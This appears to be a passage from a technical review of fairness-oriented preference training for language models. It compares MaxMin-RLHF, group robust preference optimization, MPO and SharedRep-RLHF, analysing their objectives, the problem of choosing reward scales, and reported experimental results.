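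The proof first shows that the pooled model fits the average of the groups' choice probabilities. If annotators in the two-answer example choose with Bradley–Terry noise, the majority picks A 73% of the time and the minority 27%. The pooled figure is 64%, 9 points below the majority's and 37 points above the minority's.

The proof squares the difference in rewards, but the final formula omits the square, so the stated bound is too large. The qualitative conclusion still holds because each group has only one best policy, and the pooled reward generally leads to a different one.

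"Impossibility" also overstates the theorem, since no single policy can be best for two groups that want different things, whatever the training objective. In the example with $\beta=1$, the pooled reward leaves a gap of 0.02 for the majority and 0.30 for the minority. The max-min policy still leaves a gap of 0.12 for each group.

### Training on the worst-served group

Preference data rarely show which group an annotator belongs to, so MaxMin-RLHF first has to infer it:

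1. Start with one reward model for each assumed group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives that person's choices the highest probability.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators' comparisons, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Score the current policy's responses with every reward model and find the group with the lowest average.
5. Update the policy with PPO on that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty, and return to step 4.

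Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden memberships and refitting the models. In the two-answer example, if the policy gives A 60% of the time, it serves the minority worse than the majority, so training raises the share of B. Once B passes 50%, training switches to the majority's reward, so the policy stays near an even split.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF with GPT-2 on film reviews, where 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The test was easy because the two preferences barely conflict.

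In a larger test with Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 played annotators with opposed tastes. EM sorted all the users correctly after four rounds. A single reward model predicted the minority's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal, but with only 42% when the majority was ten times as large. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. The table gives win rates for the majority, then the minority:

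| Majority and minority preferences | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple; expert-level | 57.5%; 60.0% | 56.0%; 52.0% | 55.1%; 45.1% |
| Concise; informative | 54.5%; 56.0% | 53.7%; 54.0% | 54.0%; 46.0% |
| Friendly; unfriendly | 57.8%; 55.6% | 55.9%; 52.6% | 56.0%; 45.0% |

Compared with the 10-to-1 models, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points and the majority's by 0.5 to 2.4. The majority's gain is surprising because the objective gives up majority reward to help the minority. Cleaner reward models may explain it, since each is trained on preferences from people who agree. But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its groups from an even split of users, so the equal-groups column is the fairer comparison. In that comparison, the minority gains 2 to 8 points and the majority 1 to 2, and most of these differences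 could be chance because there were only 50 test questions.

### A game against the group weights

The lowest of several scores is also their lowest possible weighted average, the one that puts all the weight on the worst score. If $R_g(\pi)$ is group $g$'s reward minus the KL penalty, then

$$\max_\pi \min_g R_g(\pi) \;=\; \max_\pi \min_{\alpha}\; \sum_g \alpha_g R_g(\pi), \qquad \alpha_g\ge 0,\;\; \sum_g \alpha_g = 1$$

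The policy plays against an adversary who sets the group weights $\alpha$, much as MAESTRO trains against the least favorable weightings of objectives. When the policy can be any distribution, a minimax theorem lets us swap the maximization over policies and the minimization over weights. The best policy for each set of weights then has the familiar closed form, and the adversary chooses the weights that minimize its value. In the example with $\beta=1$, this value is 0.62 when all the weight is on one group and 0.5 when the weights are equal, so the adversary chooses equal weights even though the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population.

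These weights are also Lagrange multipliers. The max-min problem amounts to raising a floor $t$ as far as possible while keeping $R_g\ge t$ for every group. Its Lagrangian is

$$t+\sum_g\alpha_g\,(R_g-t) \;=\; \Big(1-\sum_g\alpha_g\Big)\,t+\sum_g\alpha_g R_g$$

The Lagrangian has a finite maximum over the floor $t$ only if the multipliers, which act as group weights, sum to one. The optimization determines the floor, whereas developers have to choose a cost budget. At the optimum, every group with a positive weight is exactly at the floor. The max-min policy also maximizes one particular weighted sum of the rewards, but training can oscillate on the way to it, as in Safe RLHF. MaxMin-RLHF is an extreme case because its weights jump between 0 and 1.

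### Group robust preference optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same game to DPO. They minimize the DPO loss of the group that currently has the highest loss. Their abbreviation, GRPO, is the same as that of group relative policy optimization, but the methods are unrelated. If group $g$ supplies $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons, each training step works as follows:

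1. Draw a group in proportion to its data, then draw one of its preference pairs, with DPO loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply the group's weight $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta N\ell/N_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to one.
3. Update the policy on this pair, with the gradient multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

A group with a fifth of the data is sampled a fifth of the time, but each of its pairs is weighted five times as heavily, so the group's size does not affect its overall influence. The group weights depend on accumulated loss. If one group's loss stays at 0.9 and another's at 0.4, with $\eta=0.01$, equal weights become about 62% and 38% after 100 steps and 92% and 8% after 500. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the policy parameters, averaged over training steps, approach the optimum when training changes only the network's last layer.

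They also put a description of the group in the prompt, so the policy can give A to one group and B to the other. They prove that the ideal policy is then the same as for ordinary, unweighted training. The weighting matters only because a real network has limited data and capacity, so learning one group's preferences can interfere with learning another's.

The main experiment used Gemma-2B, trained on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan with a version of the method based on IPO's squared loss. Compared with ordinary IPO, it reduced the worst group's loss, raised that group's accuracy and narrowed the differences between groups. It gave extra weight to the two groups whose answers the model had ranked least accurately before preference training. But the preferred response in each pair was a country's most common answer, so an opinion held by 51% of Egyptians counted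 the same as one held by 95%, and the method did not protect minorities within a country.

### MPO: choosing the weights after training

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, train one policy $\pi_k$ for each preference and leave the game until afterwards. Their method, mixing preference optimization (MPO), combines the specialists' probabilities by the same formula as MOD. MOD takes the weights from the user, while MPO finds them by minimizing

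$$F(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\sum_y\prod_k\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\alpha_k}\right]$$

The sum is 1 if the specialists are identical and smaller the less they overlap. MPO starts from equal weights. At each step it samples a prompt and several responses from the reference model, estimates the slope $v_k$ of $F$ in each weight, and updates

$$\alpha_k\leftarrow\frac{\alpha_k\,e^{-\eta v_k}}{\sum_j\alpha_j\,e^{-\eta v_j}}$$

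The final weights are the average over all steps. No network needs retraining, but generating text costs as much as with MOD.

Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen 2.5-7B with specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared the answers with the reference model's. The table shows each method's lowest win rate across the three objectives:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
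| Best specialist | 44.4% | 47.6% |
| Rewarded soups, equal weights | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

MPO did best at both settings. However, the reference model would win half the time against itself, so at $\beta=0.1$ every method did worse than the reference model by the max-min standard.

### Which group is worst off?

A max-min objective compares one group's score with another's, but comparisons within a group don't say where its scale starts. In the two-answer example without a KL penalty, keep the majority's rewards at 1 for A and 0 for B and change only the minority's:

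| Minority's reward for A | Minority's reward for B | Share of B in the max-min policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% |
| −1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 2 | 33% |

The first three rows describe the same preferences, but an arbitrary constant determines whether the minority gets its answer always, half the time or never. In the last row, the minority has either stronger preferences or more consistent choices, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish. The minority gets its answer less often there because its higher scores make it look better off.

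This also undermines a lemma in *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) that identifies the worst-off group as the one whose optimal policy is most spread out over responses. Adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's optimal policy.

One common fix rescales each reward model's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which treats every group as caring equally. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the rescaling produces an even split in all four rows.

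MPO subtracts a different quantity on each prompt, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Wang and colleagues describe this as putting the rewards on a shared scale. More precisely, the quantity is the highest KL-penalized reward the group could get on that prompt, so MPO compares groups by how far each falls short of its own best policy, $\pi_k$. This shortfall equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$ and does not change when a constant is added to the group's reward.

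The choice of units still affects the result. With the last row's rewards and $\beta=1$, MPO gives the minority its answer 60% of the time, while max-min on the raw rewards still gives it 33%, because a group with more at stake appears better off when measured by raw reward but worse off when measured by shortfall. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another method based on the same principle, MinMax-DPO, which learns preference types with EM and then minimizes the largest regret across groups.

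### Small groups and noisy groups

Measuring each group's shortfall from its lowest achievable loss also helps when a group's choices are noisy. If a group's members choose at random, the average DPO loss on their comparisons cannot fall below 0.69. Group robust preference optimization would keep moving weight to this group, even though training could not lower its loss any further. An objective based on shortfalls would not, because the group's shortfall would be zero, but developers would have to estimate the lowest achievable loss.

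Small groups cause a different problem. MaxMin-RLHF fits the minority's reward model only to the minority's comparisons, then trains the policy on that model whenever the minority scores lowest. With few comparisons, the policy may be optimizing for the reward model's errors. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns a common layer of features from all groups' data and gives each group's reward model its own weights on those features.

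Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews and grade-school math. For reviews, both groups liked short text and the minority also wanted it to be positive. For math, both wanted correct answers, but the majority wanted them brief and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The minority's average scores were:

| Minority share of data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Math, MaxMin-RLHF | Math, SharedRep-RLHF |
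|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training on the true rewards scored 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for math. Sharing features helped on both tasks when the minority was small, but separate models did better on math once the minority made up 15% of the data. MaxMin-RLHF's math score is lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, so the results probably vary between runs by more than the reported error margins of about 0.003.

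SharedRep-RLHF's theoretical error bound for each group depends only on the total number of comparisons. The bound can't hold for a group with no comparisons of its own, because nothing in the data would determine that group's weights.

### What the majority gives up

In the two-answer example, max-min lowers the average reward across the population from 0.8 to 0.5. The tradeoff is far worse if the only alternative to A is a bland answer that gives everyone a reward of 0.05. Max-min then always picks the bland answer, so the majority loses 0.95 and the minority gains 0.05. Minimizing the largest shortfall would instead choose A 95% of the time.

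Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case objective may be too conservative, and they propose a blend:

$$(1-\chi)\times\text{average loss}+\chi\times\text{worst group's loss}$$

In the 80/20 example, applying this blend to rewards without a KL penalty gives A every time until $\chi$ reaches 0.375, when the output jumps to an even split. A KL penalty would make the change gradual. They leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work, so developers again have to set a weight.

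### Finding the groups

All of this requires knowing the groups or inferring them, and anonymous comparisons may not be enough to infer them. If 64% of judgments favor A, there may be two opposed groups, as in the noisy version of the example, or everyone may pick A 64% of the time. Asking the same people twice would help distinguish these cases, because they would repeat their answer 61% of the time in the first case and 54% in the second.

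*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that even averaging the groups' rewards correctly requires some information about annotators, at least knowing that two judgments came from the same person. It adds that EM has no guarantees here and that identifying the types requires extra assumptions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses collecting richer feedback, such as three-way instead of two-way judgments.

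Most of the evidence still comes from artificial groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) finds that averaged rewards under-serve minorities, but it uses controlled preference data and fixed clusters. It leaves adaptive clustering and production data to later work.

### A different answer for each group

A system that knows which groups a user belongs to can give different users different mixtures of answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train such a policy for groups that may overlap. Their algorithm keeps one distribution over responses for each group and serves each user a weighted mix of the distributions for that user's groups. After every comparison, it shifts those distributions toward the winning response and adjusts their weights. The goal is a policy that no fixed distribution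 would beat, on average, in comparisons within any group. The method doesn't compare scores between groups.

They measure success by distortion, which is the average utility a group would get from its own best fixed distribution, divided by what it gets from the policy. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and people choose by the Bradley–Terry model with utility differences multiplied by $\kappa$, then with enough data every group's distortion is at most

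$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\kappa}+1}{e^{\kappa}-1}$$

The bound is 1.08 for $\kappa=1$ and 2.07 for $\kappa=4$. It grows without limit as choices become more consistent, because perfectly consistent choices contain no information about how strongly people hold their preferences.

Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person and evaluating six overlapping groups. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with their method. It averaged 1.28 with a method that learned one distribution for the whole population, which was worse than the 1.12 from choosing a coffee at random. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" in the role of 16 personas. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with their method and 1.36 with the population-wide method.

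Neither test trained a language model. Each used a single question with a handful of fixed responses. The method also requires each user's group when answering them, as well as during training, and some of the coffee groups depended on age, gender and whether people had children.
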